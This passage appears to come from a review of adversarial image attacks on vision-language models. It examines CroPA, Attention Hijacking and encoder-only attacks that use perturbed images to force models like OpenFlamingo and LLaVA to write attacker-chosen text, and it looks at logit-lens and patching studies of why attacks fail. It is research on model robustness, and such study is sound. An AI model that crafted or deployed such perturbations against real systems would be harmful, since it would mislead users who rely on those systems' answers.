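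The researchers should also record each target's initial gap and estimate L before the attack, then repeat the failed attacks with larger budgets. If the margin condition explains the failures, targets with small gaps and large values of L should become reachable first. If a target remained out of reach even with no limit on changes to the image, the failure would have another cause, such as a failed search or an answer that the last layer cannot select.

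## Forcing a fixed text from models that write their answers

The principle that incompatible answers are hard to reach comes from models that pick an answer from a list. Xu and colleagues' attack on two such models forced fewer than 8 percent of the answers in the nonsense set. Attacks on generative vision-language models have been far more successful. One altered photograph can make such a model reply "metaphor" to almost every question about the image, including those that ask for a number.

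### One image for every prompt

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, asked whether one altered image could make a model write the same text whatever the user asks. An image made with a single prompt rarely does this. When they made images that produced "unknown" with one prompt, the model OpenFlamingo gave that reply to only 24 percent of a varied set of questions. Making the image with several prompts at once helps:

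minimise over δ:  Σᵢ L(x + δ, Qᵢ, T)

Here x is the source image, δ is the change to it, the Qᵢ are the prompts, T is the target text and L is the cross-entropy for T. Success on the same questions rose to 67 percent with ten prompts, but only to 70 percent with 100 prompts.

Their cross-prompt attack, CroPA, makes the practice prompts harder instead of more numerous. It adds a second change, η, to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, and chooses η to make the target less probable:

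minimise over δ, maximise over η:  L(x + δ, Q + η, T)

The algorithm alternates between the image and the prompt, usually taking several steps on the image for each step on the prompt. It then discards η, and the attacker uses the image with ordinary prompts. Because the image was trained to produce the target even with prompts adjusted to prevent it, it is more likely to work with new prompts. With ten prompts, CroPA reached 92 percent. The altered prompts also cover cases that no written prompt could, because each altered word vector stayed closest to its original word and so did not match any other text.

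A failure in this test is only weak evidence that a target is hard to reach, and it means less than a failure in the earlier experiments. Xu and colleagues made a new image for each question, whereas CroPA needs one image to work for all of them. If that image fails on some prompt, another image made for that prompt alone might succeed. A success with CroPA is still strong evidence that the target is reachable.

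### Six target texts

Luo and colleagues tested six target texts on OpenFlamingo with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted only exact matches. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiment using the original code. Each cell below gives the original success rate followed by the reproduced one, in percent:

| Target text | General questions | Questions about the particular image | Classification prompts | Captioning prompts |
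|---|---|---|---|---|
| metaphor | 96 / 98 | 99 / 99 | 92 / 91 | 62 / 58 |
| I am sorry | 90 / 86 | 96 / 93 | 75 / 72 | 72 / 69 |
| unknown | 92 / 97 | 98 / 99 | 70 / 71 | 34 / 42 |
| very good | 95 / 96 | 97 / 99 | 64 / 61 | 27 / 25 |
| too late | 90 / 93 | 95 / 96 | 73 / 70 | 20 / 18 |
| not sure | 88 / 88 | 86 / 89 | 30 / 24 | 17 / 0.1 |

The general questions could apply to any photograph. Luo and colleagues list roughly 190, of which more than half are yes-or-no questions, such as "Are there balloons in the image?", and about a quarter begin "How many". "Metaphor" is the wrong type of answer to both kinds, but in the original test the attack failed to produce it for only 4 percent of general questions. If the test covered the list evenly, the model answered "metaphor" to more than four-fifths of the "How many" questions, even if every failure was among them.

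The target is the same kind as in the nonsense set, but the result is almost the opposite. A looser budget does not explain the difference, because limiting the change in each colour value to 16 keeps the root-mean-square error at or below 16, and Xu and colleagues allowed 20. The principle therefore fails for questions put to OpenFlamingo.

The choice of target also mattered least on questions, where the original success rates all lie between 86 and 99 percent, compared with 17 to 72 percent on captioning prompts. The principle would lead us to expect the largest effect on questions, because a yes-or-no question has only two compatible answers, while a request for a caption allows a huge range of texts.

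### The dispute over meaning

Luo and colleagues conclude that success is not associated with the target's meaning or with how common its words are. The target "metaphor" succeeded more often than "not sure", even though, as they note, "not sure" is a reasonable reply to a question about an image and "metaphor" is a much less usual one. They also argue that length does not determine success, since "I am sorry" did better overall than "unknown".

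The comparison shows that a target need not be a sensible reply, but its meaning may still matter. In the original results, "not sure" came last on all four kinds of prompt and "metaphor" came first on three, so some property of the texts evidently matters. The six texts differ in meaning, length and frequency, so the comparison cannot rule out any of the three.

In their introduction, Mittal and colleagues endorse the claim that success is independent of the target text's meaning and word frequency, but they later report that CroPA does poorly on classification and captioning. It does especially poorly with texts such as "too late" and "not sure", which are abstract and have little visual content.

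Their table only partly supports that second statement. "Not sure" is weak on both tasks, but "too late" is weak only on captioning. On classification it reached 70 percent, about the same as "unknown" and "I am sorry". "Metaphor" is surely as abstract as "too late", and it reached 91 percent on classification and 58 percent on captioning.

The reproduction otherwise agrees closely with the original, and 22 of its 24 success rates are within six points of the original figures. Both exceptions are in captioning, where "unknown" rose from 34 to 42 percent and "not sure" fell from 17 to 0.1 percent. Luo and colleagues report a standard deviation of only about one point for their "not sure" figure, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the fall. Mittal and colleagues therefore found an even larger effect of the target text than the original study did, which makes their endorsement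 of independence harder to understand.

### Whether the target fits the form of the output

Another possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that the target must fit the form of output the prompt calls for, whatever the target means. Answers to questions are usually short, so all six texts would qualify. Many classification prompts require one word, which would favour "metaphor" over "not sure". Captioning prompts require a description, and "not sure" does not look like one. Compatibility would then still matter, but in a much looser sense than in the nonsense set. For example, "metaphor" could replace a number because both are short answers.

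Luo and colleagues tested six more targets, apparently on the same model, which allow a rough check:

| Target text | General questions (%) | Questions about the particular image (%) | Classification prompts (%) | Captioning prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kidnap | 94 | 96 | 88 | 81 |
| suicide | 84 | 91 | 91 | 78 |
| bomb | 80 | 90 | 94 | 70 |
| I need a new phone | 83 | 85 | 77 | 70 |
| I cannot answer | 58 | 67 | 33 | 20 |
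| I do not know | 70 | 80 | 43 | 4 |

The classification results mostly fit. The five single-word targets averaged 87 percent and the seven longer ones 56 percent, though "I need a new phone" did better than "unknown".

The captioning results do not fit. "I need a new phone" and "I do not know" are both short first-person sentences, and neither describes a picture, but one succeeded on 70 percent of prompts and the other on 4 percent. "Kidnap", a single word, did better than either. (The table prints the second sentence as "I do not knnow". If the attack used that spelling, an exact match would have required the model to make the same mistake. But "I cannot answer" was also weak, at 20 percent.)

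In captioning alone, target texts that mention a thing or an event did well and admissions of ignorance did badly. This resembles Mittal and colleagues' suggestion about visual content, but "I am sorry" and "metaphor" are again exceptions. With only twelve texts, it is also easy to find some pattern after seeing the results. A proper test would use targets of equal length and ask for the same caption both as a single word and as a full sentence.

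The properties of the text cannot be the whole explanation, because another model gave very different results for the same text. CroPA forced "unknown" on 84 percent of captioning prompts on BLIP-2, compared with 34 percent on OpenFlamingo. Mittal and colleagues report a similar gap for "too late", with 82 percent on BLIP-2 and 18 percent on OpenFlamingo. (Two of the five target texts in their BLIP-2 table have exactly the same figures as in the OpenFlamingo table, probably through a copying error, so the rest of that table deserves some caution.)

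Some of the captioning failures also reflect the attack's limits. Mittal and colleagues added a second objective that moves features inside the image encoder towards those of a picture representing the target, which raised the captioning success rate for "bomb" on OpenFlamingo from 67 to 91 percent. They did not report this test for "not sure", where it would have been more informative.

When Luo and colleagues doubled the budget from 16/255 to 32/255, success with "unknown" rose from 34 to 42 percent on captioning prompts but fell from 70 to 59 percent on classification prompts. Every image allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so the fall must have happened because CroPA's search failed to find images that worked as well for classification as those it had found within the smaller budget.

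### How an image can override the question

In the models that Xu and colleagues attacked, MCB's question vector and N2NMN's layout of modules depend only on the question, so an attacker cannot alter them by changing the image.

Generative models offer less protection of this kind. In models such as LLaVA, the language model can use the visual tokens whenever it generates a token. If the visual tokens come before the prompt's tokens, they can also affect how the model processes the prompt, so what it computes from the words "How many" may change with the image. In OpenFlamingo, the layers added for image features likewise let the image affect every token.

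The attacker can also benefit from the model writing one token at a time. Once the model has written "not", that word becomes part of the context and may make "sure" more likely. Language models learn to follow instructions such as "reply only with this word", and an altered image might produce visual tokens with a similar effect. That would explain why the type of answer requested matters so little, though CroPA's success rates alone cannot confirm it.

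Wang and colleagues express the competition between image and question as a margin, which is how far the next token of the target is ahead of its strongest rival. Their approximate lower bound has this form:

margin ≥ α · (attention to the image) − γ · (attention to the question) − β

The factor α measures how strongly the image features favour the target's next token, γ measures how much a different question could disturb it, and β covers everything else, including approximation errors. The model writes the whole target if the margin stays positive at every token. The attention weights sum to one, so more weight on the image tends to leave less for the question.

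In the simplest version of the argument for hard targets, the question adds a fixed amount to the gap that the attacker must close. Here the attacker can also reduce the question's influence. The bound does not predict which targets will succeed, because it relies on a linear approximation and on constants that are hard to measure.

Mittal and colleagues argue that a generative model's design also affects how hard targeted attacks are. They say BLIP-2 combines visual and textual features early, so the image keeps its influence throughout the reply. They think the image's influence fades in OpenFlamingo and LLaVA as the reply gets longer, which would make targeted attacks harder. This fits the captioning gap between BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, but those models also differ in their language models and training. Attacks on LLaVA and similar models have since succeeded with quite long replies.

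### Attacks that hold when the question changes

The attack by Wang and colleagues, Attention Hijacking, adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy for the target text. This term penalises the image until the average visual token receives at least 1.5 times as much attention as the average prompt token while the model writes the target. They tested each image with the question used to make it, with rewordings of that question, and with questions taken from other images. The table compares their method with ordinary projected gradient descent on questions from the VQA data. The budget was 16/255, and each cell gives the ordinary attack's success rate followed by that of Attention Hijacking, in percent:

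| Model | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66 / 93 | 50 / 81 | 14 / 59 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92 / 97 | 65 / 96 | 15 / 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38 / 92 | 31 / 87 | 4 / 73 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98 / 99 | 84 / 93 | 25 / 68 |

These figures are averages over five target texts, most of which would be acceptable replies to almost any question, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." or a request to repeat the question. "Hello, Good morning." is a clearer mismatch, but the averages do not show how often the attack produced it. The table is therefore good evidence that one image can work for many questions, but much weaker evidence that it can force an answer that does not fit the question.

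In another experiment, they tested incompatible answers directly by trying to make InternVL-2.5 write lists of random words, beginning "apple chair river happy walk blue". Such a list is both the wrong type and the wrong form of answer for any ordinary question. When asked the question used to make the image, the model wrote the exact list more than 90 percent of the time for lists of up to 60 words. Success fell for longer lists, especially with unrelated questions, but some attacks still worked at 100 words. This is strong evidence against the principle for InternVL-2.5, and also against the idea that a target must fit the requested form.

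The attention term mainly helps an image work with new questions. When Wang and colleagues removed it from an attack on InternVL-2.5, the attack still produced the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." every time with the original question. With unrelated questions, its success rate fell from 99.6 to 14 percent. A target can be easy to reach for one question even when the image fails on most others, so CroPA's captioning failures don't necessarily mean that its targets were hard to reach.

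An altered image can also force a model's reply to some questions while leaving its answers to others mostly unchanged. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to protect private information in photographs while keeping the photographs useful. They alternated between making BLIP-2 answer "Unknown" to private questions such as "How old is this woman?" and preserving its answers to ordinary ones such as "Is there any building?" The altered images produced "Unknown" for 93 percent of the private questions, and 92 percent of the ordinary answers stayed nearly the same. Most of the test questions had not been used to make the images. CroPA, when used with both kinds of question, did about as well on the private ones but preserved only 43 percent of the ordinary answers.

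The model must still be using the question here, since the question's wording determines whether the attack takes effect. An attack can therefore force a text without suppressing the question's influence. But "Unknown" fits a question about someone's age, so this experiment does not test whether an attacker could be equally selective with "metaphor".

### Disrupting an answer without choosing it

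An attacker needs much less control to damage answers to unknown questions than to choose the reply. *QAVA* describes an untargeted attack that uses ten random questions, which need not concern the image, to disturb the output of the module linking the image encoder to the language model. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, this lowered InstructBLIP's VQA score from 78.0 to 44.9 on questions unknown to the attacker. An attack on the model's final output that used all 50 test questions lowered the score only slightly further, to 42.4.

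Yes-or-no answers held up best, falling from 94 to 74, while answers that were neither yes-or-no nor numbers fell from 67 to 22. A model that had lost all useful information from the image could still guess many yes-or-no answers correctly, so the smaller drop does not necessarily show that a language prior protected them.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured disruption and control separately. They made an image that pushed several models towards a chosen phrase, then used another network to convert it into noise for ordinary photographs. By their automatic measure, the noise changed the reply in 66.4 percent of 6,615 pairs. Content related to the target appeared in 50 replies, or 0.76 percent, and the phrase itself appeared nearly word for word in two.

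This result seems to favour the principle, but the attack was much less direct than CroPA. The conversion network received only a 768-number summary of the first image and was not trained to preserve a particular phrase. This mattered a great deal on BLIP-2, where none of the 2,205 replies changed measurably under the converted noise, whereas CroPA, with the same limit of 16/255, made the model write exactly "unknown" for more than 80 percent of every kind of prompt.

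The few successes in *VisInject* suggest that compatibility matters. They occurred mostly on screenshots and documents, where an address or account number is already a plausible reply to a request to read out text. But there were only seven source images, so this effect is hard to separate from their other peculiarities.

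## Where inside the model an attack fails

An attack on a generative model can fail at several points. The altered pixels may barely change the image encoder's output, the projector may remove the change, or the language model may receive it and still not give the answer the attacker wants. Arokiaraj and colleagues looked for the failure point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their attack's loss suggested almost complete success, but the model still described the original photograph. They concluded that an attack's success depends largely on the prior of the language model (the decoder) rather than on the image encoder. If they are right, Xu and colleagues' explanation for hard targets also applies to models that write their answers.

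### The logit lens

Their main tool was the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every layer, but converts it into token scores only after the last one. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier:

zᵢ(ℓ) = wᵢ · LN(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LN is the model's final normalisation step, wᵢ is the output weight vector of token i, and zᵢ(ℓ) is that token's provisional logit. The token with the highest logit has rank 1, and the model would output it if processing stopped at that layer. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2's input ends with "model with 175". The top-ranked next token is "million" at an earlier layer, but a comma at the final layer.

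The logit lens works because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so early and late states tend to represent words in similar ways, though not always. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The lens can also miss information that the model has. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that called for repeating the word "plasma", the word ranked poorly until the last few layers, although the model must have kept track of it. Later layers can also overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

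The lens is even less reliable on image tokens. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 vision-language models, and it gave words related to the image for only 24 percent of image tokens. Their own method, which compares each image token with words in the context of whole sentences, did so for 68 percent. The lens did worst in the early layers. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), it gave "plate", "white" and "round" for image tokens from a plate only from the middle layers onward.

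### A loss near zero and an unchanged reply

Arokiaraj and colleagues attacked 200 photographs of everyday scenes, trying to make the model caption each one "A coconut." They chose a coconut because it is unlike any of the dataset's object categories. With a budget of 16/255, they ran 500 steps of projected gradient descent against the image encoder alone and then 500 against the whole model.

The second stage used teacher forcing, which means calculating each target token's probability as if the model had already written the tokens before it. The target has three tokens ("A", "coconut" and the full stop), and the loss is their average:

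loss = −⅓ [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂)]

When a model writes freely, each word it produces depends on its own earlier words, not on those of the target answer. If it begins with "The", it no longer matters how probable "coconut" would have been after "A". An attack can therefore do better on a loss computed with the target's earlier words supplied than in the model's actual replies.

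They sorted the photographs into three groups. On 38 susceptible images, the encoder stage ended with a loss below 0.5 and the model's reply mentioned a coconut. On 9 others, the loss was also below 0.5, but the reply did not mention a coconut. They called the remaining 153, with a loss of 0.5 or more, resistant.

Pixel statistics such as texture and edge density hardly predicted which images were susceptible, and nine of them together explained about 7 percent of the variation in the encoder-stage loss. The subject of the photograph seemed to matter more. Between half and two-thirds of the photographs of trucks and trains were susceptible, but none of those of birds or beds were. Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest that the prior protects images with one obvious subject, though their 200 photographs include only a few of each kind.

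They then used the logit lens to measure how far the attack moved "coconut" in the ranking of 152,064 tokens. A negative number means that the word moved towards the top:

| Group | Images measured | Change in rank at the projector's output | Change in rank at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Low loss, reply unaffected | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant | 50 of 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

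At the projector's output, the attack had moved all three groups towards the target. In the resistant group, the shift reversed around layers 15 to 18 of the decoder's 28, and the target word ended up lower than it was for the clean images. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret this as the decoder amplifying the corrupted signal in susceptible images and suppressing it in resistant ones. They suspect that the suppressing prior comes from the feed-forward sublayers, which process each position separately.

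### The rank that never changed

They say the gap between the loss and the reply arises at the second token. After "A", the word "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 photographs, both clean and attacked. They call this an architectural constant and conclude that no perturbation within the budget can change the prior at that step.

The rank of "coconut" was identical for 200 different photographs, so it did not depend on the image. A model that captions photographs correctly must use the image to choose the noun after "A", so the rank of "coconut" should differ at least slightly between a photograph of a train and one of a bird. The image did affect other measurements in the same study, including the probability of "A", which the attack lowered by 0.25 to 0.33 on average.

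A measurement error would explain the constant at least as well. The reading would be the same for every photograph if the image was left out by mistake, or if the reading was taken before the image tokens, since each position in the decoder can draw only on earlier positions.

The rank is also hard to reconcile with the loss. If 3,487 tokens rank above "coconut", its probability is at most 1 in 3,488 and its loss is at least 8.16. Even if the other two tokens each had a probability of 1, the average loss over the three would be at least 2.7. An average near zero therefore cannot be masking a failure on the second token, as Arokiaraj and colleagues argue it is. The first token adds to the discrepancy, since "A" was the model's first choice for fewer than a quarter of the images in every group. For the other images, its probability was at most 0.5 and its loss at least 0.69.

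The constant doesn't explain the successes either. The model never ranked "coconut" first after "A", yet 38 replies contained the word. It must have come up in some other context, where it evidently ranked much higher.

### Whether the decoder decides

The layer-by-layer ranks do not depend on the suspicious measurement, but they support the conclusion less well than Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest. In the susceptible group, the shift towards the target shrank from 5,724 places at the projector to 3,754 at the last layer. It grew only in the group of nine images whose replies never mentioned a coconut, so amplification cannot explain why the word appeared. Even in the susceptible group, "coconut" had an average rank of about 15,000 at the last layer for the attacked images, far too low for the model to write it.

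The claim that the encoder treats all images alike also conflicts with how they defined the groups. They counted an image as resistant if the encoder stage ended with a high loss, regardless of what the model then wrote, so the groups differed at the encoder from the start. The model produced the word for 38 of the 47 images with a low encoder loss, which suggests that success at the encoder matters a great deal. A simple classifier trained on the projector's output also distinguished susceptible from resistant images fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Arokiaraj and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because the encoder loss that defines the groups comes from the same features.

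The language prior, p(a | Q), is the same for all 200 photographs because the prompt is the same. It might make "coconut" a hard answer to produce in general, but it cannot by itself explain why the attack worked on 38 images and not on others. The decoder's weights are also the same for every image, so any difference between susceptible and resistant images must reach the decoder through the image tokens.

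Research on defences also suggests that robustness depends on the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that training on adversarial images made a standard model worse on both clean and attacked images, but helped a model that started with a robust encoder. Randomly transforming the input image, which happens before the language model receives anything, raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models.

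Two other studies locate effects before the decoder, but neither is conclusive. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) examined 500 successful attacks and found a relative change of 5.7 percent in the image tokens, compared with 2.6 percent in the text tokens' states at deep layers. But a small change can have a large effect if it is in the right direction, and the study had no failed attacks for comparison. Liu and Lao attribute BLIP-2's resistance to its connector, which passes the image through a small set of learned query tokens. However, CroPA made BLIP-2 output chosen text within the same budget, so the connector can't be much of a barrier to a direct attack.

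Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the model's layers is correlational and covers only one model and one target. Attention Hijacking casts doubt on whether the language prior was impossible to overcome, because its attack produced most of its target outputs on the same model family within the same budget.

### Images that contradict expectation

A language prior can override an image even without an attack. Vankadaru and DuTell used the same odd images, such as the pirate with the eagle, to trace how this happens inside their eleven open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured the margin, the logit of the answer shown in the image minus the logit of the expected answer.

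They found that two cues affect which answer wins, and that their effects add:

log-odds that the image wins = a · log(clarity) − b · (prior strength) + c

Clarity is 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of size σ, and prior strength is the expected answer's lead, in logits, when the model has no image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a is 0.13 and b is 0.14. If an image has 4 to 1 odds of winning, then by this formula a blur of size 10 would reduce the odds to about 2.2 to 1, a prior stronger by five logits would reduce them to about 2 to 1, and both together would make them roughly even. These are only tendencies, since clarity and prior strength explain little of the variation between individual images.

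Vankadaru and DuTell then intervened at successive stages, beginning with the pixels. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model. Greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. In a fully blurred image, restoring only the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points. But in a clear image, sharpening the object or cropping to it did not help.

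They used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another to test whether those states affect the answer. They ran each model on a clean image and replaced some of the hidden states with those from a run on a greyscale copy. In early layers, this lowered the margin only when they replaced states at the image positions. In late layers, patching had an effect mainly at the position where the answer begins. The shift happened 53 to 74 percent of the way through the decoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it happened at 73 percent, around layer 20, slightly later than the reversal that Arokiaraj and colleagues observed in the same model.

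A small set of attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carries evidence from the image into the answer. In seven of the eight architectures, disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the image rather than the prior, while disabling random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5 percent. Where the prior had overridden the image, amplifying the heads threefold restored the image-based answer in only 12 to 33 percent of cases. On a second dataset, they had a larger effect than random heads in only five of nine models.

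The models used the same route when the image agreed with the prior, so there is no sign of a special mechanism that suppresses conflicting images. The models seem to process the image's evidence in the usual way, but the prior is stronger and outweighs it.

### Evidence that arrives but does not win

Several other causal studies from 2026 also found that a model can represent the image correctly and still give the answer favored by the language prior. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' hidden states for images of blue and yellow bananas. The states differed about as much when a model wrongly called the blue banana yellow as when it correctly called it blue.

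They also copied the model's internal states from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. Copying the states at every position changed 60 to 84 percent of answers to the one the prior favours, and the image positions accounted for most of the effect. Copying only the last position changed at most 1 percent. This mainly shows that the image tokens still carry the colour at that depth, because a model that receives a yellow banana's tokens should answer "yellow". They instead treat it as causal evidence that the failure lies in how the model weighs the image against the prior.

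Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, paired normal images with edited versions, such as a two-legged ostrich edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. Swapping the last position's state between paired images had little effect until late in the decoder. The largest increase in effect came at layer 27 of 36, almost all of it from attention and none from the feed-forward sublayer. This counts against the mechanism Arokiaraj and colleagues suspected, at least in the smaller model.

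Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that models follow the image by default and need extra processing to answer from the language prior. They showed five models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was or what colour such objects usually are. Disabling 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the attention heads switched 68 to 96 percent of the usual-colour answers to the colour in the image, but changed at most 7.5 percent of the answers about the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling the feed-forward sublayers they had identified switched 29 percent of the usual-colour answers, compared with 68 percent for the heads.

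Their question asked for the prior, so the heads they found may simply retrieve general knowledge on request, and may not be responsible when a prior influences the answer to a question about the image. When the image showed an object in a different colour, the models gave its usual colour only 18 to 56 percent of the time. An image can evidently override a prior even when the user asks for it, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

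In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) warns against treating logit-lens readings as causes. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the lens ranked the correct answer first at some middle layer in 91 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, so the word's rank at those layers did not determine the reply. Zhang also patched the layers and found almost no effect, but the test was badly suited to finding one. For example, when the model wrongly answered "no", Zhang inserted a state from an image for which "no" was correct and counted a success only if the answer became "yes", although a state that carried the answer would have reinforced the "no".

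An intervention may correct errors without identifying the one place where the prior acts. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models outdated text about where something was on a screen, then looked for the directions in which this text moved the hidden states. Removing part of the movement along those directions corrected 60 of 66 errors. Doing the same with directions fitted to shuffled data corrected 59, even though those directions described the movement less well.

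### From odd images to attacked ones

These studies make it plausible that an attack could corrupt the image tokens and still fail because the prior overrides them in the later layers, but they cannot show that failed attacks do fail this way. The eagle on the pirate's shoulder is ordinary visual evidence, not tailored to the model. A white-box attacker calculates changes through the whole network, including the heads that carry evidence to the answer, and may be able to strengthen those heads' effect as well as change what they carry. The failure of sharpening and cropping is therefore weak evidence of what a calculated change could do.

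The studies also compare answers that both fit the question, such as "eagle" and "parrot". The caption "A coconut." is false, but it too has an acceptable form. None of this evidence shows how a generative model processes an attack whose target answer doesn't fit the question, such as "seven" for the colour of someone's eyes.

Although the attacker cannot change the question, they may also be able to weaken the prior itself, because it depends partly on the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes masking the image tokens that trigger an expectation, such as those that make a pink bird recognisable as a raven. This moved probability from "black" to "pink", and across five tasks it worked better than masking the same number of other tokens. The opposite strategy may be easier, and would suit an attacker whose target is the expected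 answer. Vankadaru and DuTell note that degrading only the unexpected object can be enough to make the model answer from the prior.

Arokiaraj and colleagues could not get activation patching to work on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Vankadaru and DuTell have since used it on that model. It would directly test where an attack's effect on the target is lost if states from the model's runs on attacked photographs were copied, layer by layer, into its runs on the clean originals.

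## Whether a language prior counts as a defence

A model can answer correctly under attack for two reasons. Its image encoder may still extract what the photograph shows despite the perturbation, or the model may not need the image because the question alone makes the right answer likely. A correct answer alone doesn't show which. The difference matters because a model that calls ripe bananas yellow without needing the image will give the same answer when the bananas are green.

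Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy before and after an attack. By that measure, a model that ignored images completely would be perfectly robust, since no perturbation of the image could change its answers. A small drop in accuracy is therefore a good sign only if the model was using the image.

### Attacks on the image encoder alone

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, tested the generative models BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They calculated each perturbation using only the image encoder, moving the image's features away from those of the correct label or caption, and then gave the altered image to the whole model. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255 for the normal ones and 51/255 for the strong ones, which leaves obvious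 noise.

The normal attacks made the models' captions much less accurate. InstructBLIP's caption for a photograph was closest to one of that photograph's own captions 37.8 percent of the time before the attack and 1.9 percent after it. But LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 71.6 to 68.8 percent. Cui and colleagues call this resilience remarkable and suggest that the text of the questions helps.

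A language prior helps a great deal on ScienceQA, because many of the questions don't require the picture. *MMICL* (2023) classified 1,005 of the 2,017 test questions with images as answerable without them. One asks which animal is adapted to be camouflaged among dead leaves, and the choices are "strawberry poison frog" and "Surinam horned frog". When *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) withheld the images, the same version of LLaVA still scored 66.5 percent, compared with 24 percent for random guessing.

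Answers are harder to guess in VQA v2. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built it by matching questions with pairs of similar photographs for which the answers differ. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on both datasets, in percent. PGD is projected gradient descent, and APGD is a version that sets the step size automatically.

| Image | ScienceQA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
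| Unaltered | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| PGD, 51/255 | 64.8 | 51.2 |
| APGD, 51/255 | 68.2 | 44.6 |
| None | 66.5 | 43.0 (a 2016 question-only model) |

On ScienceQA, the image adds only about 5 points to LLaVA's score, and the normal PGD attack removed 2.8 of them, more than half. On VQA v2, the image adds about 35 points, and the same attack removed 14, or 40 percent. So the attack may have removed a larger share of the image's contribution on ScienceQA, where LLaVA looked almost immune. The comparison is rough because LLaVA could probably guess better than the small question-only model, which would make the share lost on VQA v2 larger. But it still shows that the small drop on ScienceQA is not evidence of robust vision.

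Datasets differ widely in how often models can answer correctly without the images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 image questions, with and without the images. For 46 percent of the questions, at least one model was right without the image. The accuracy gained from the images ranged from about 1 point on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM to 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about documents. On *HumanVQA*, the version of LLaVA that Cui and colleagues attacked scores 72.1 percent with images and 54.6 percent without. On the benchmark in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), accuracy without images averaged only 5 percent, so guessing could hardly explain why a model kept a high score there under attack.

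### Questions about the attacked object

On VQA v2, the attacks reduced accuracy most on "what" questions, such as those about a room, an animal or a colour, and much less on questions beginning "is", "has" or "can". Cui and colleagues attribute this to the attack changing how the encoder represents the main object, which leaves the model able to answer questions about other parts of the scene. In one example, LLaVA got the colour of a plane wrong but correctly answered whether the photograph was taken at sunset.

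That limits what an encoder-only attack can do, but it is hard to distinguish from guessing, since questions beginning with "is" or "has" usually take a yes or a no. Cui and colleagues suspect that LLaVA was guessing in another example, where it answered "Resting" when asked why a cow was lying down.

The effect is clearer on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. The strong PGD attack reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy there from 82.8 to 52.2 percent and BLIP-2's from 77.1 to 55.5 percent, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing.

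### Putting the answer in the prompt

Cui and colleagues also asked the models to name the main object in a photograph, then repeated the test with a one-sentence description of the correct object in the prompt. These are the accuracies under APGD, in percent:

| Model | Description in the prompt | Unaltered | 8/255 | 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 87.5 | 52.1 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA | Yes | 93.7 | 72.6 | 37.7 |
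| BLIP-2 | No | 86.5 | 31.4 | 2.4 |
| BLIP-2 | Yes | 97.7 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| InstructBLIP | No | 89.9 | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | 88.9 | 68.7 | 89.2 |

With the description, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP did better under the strong attack than under the normal one, and slightly better than on unaltered photographs. Cui and colleagues suspect that the strong attack left so little usable information in the image that both models took the answer from the description. Describing the wrong object would test this, because a model that relies on the text would name that object. If that happened, adding text would have given an attacker a second way to mislead the model.

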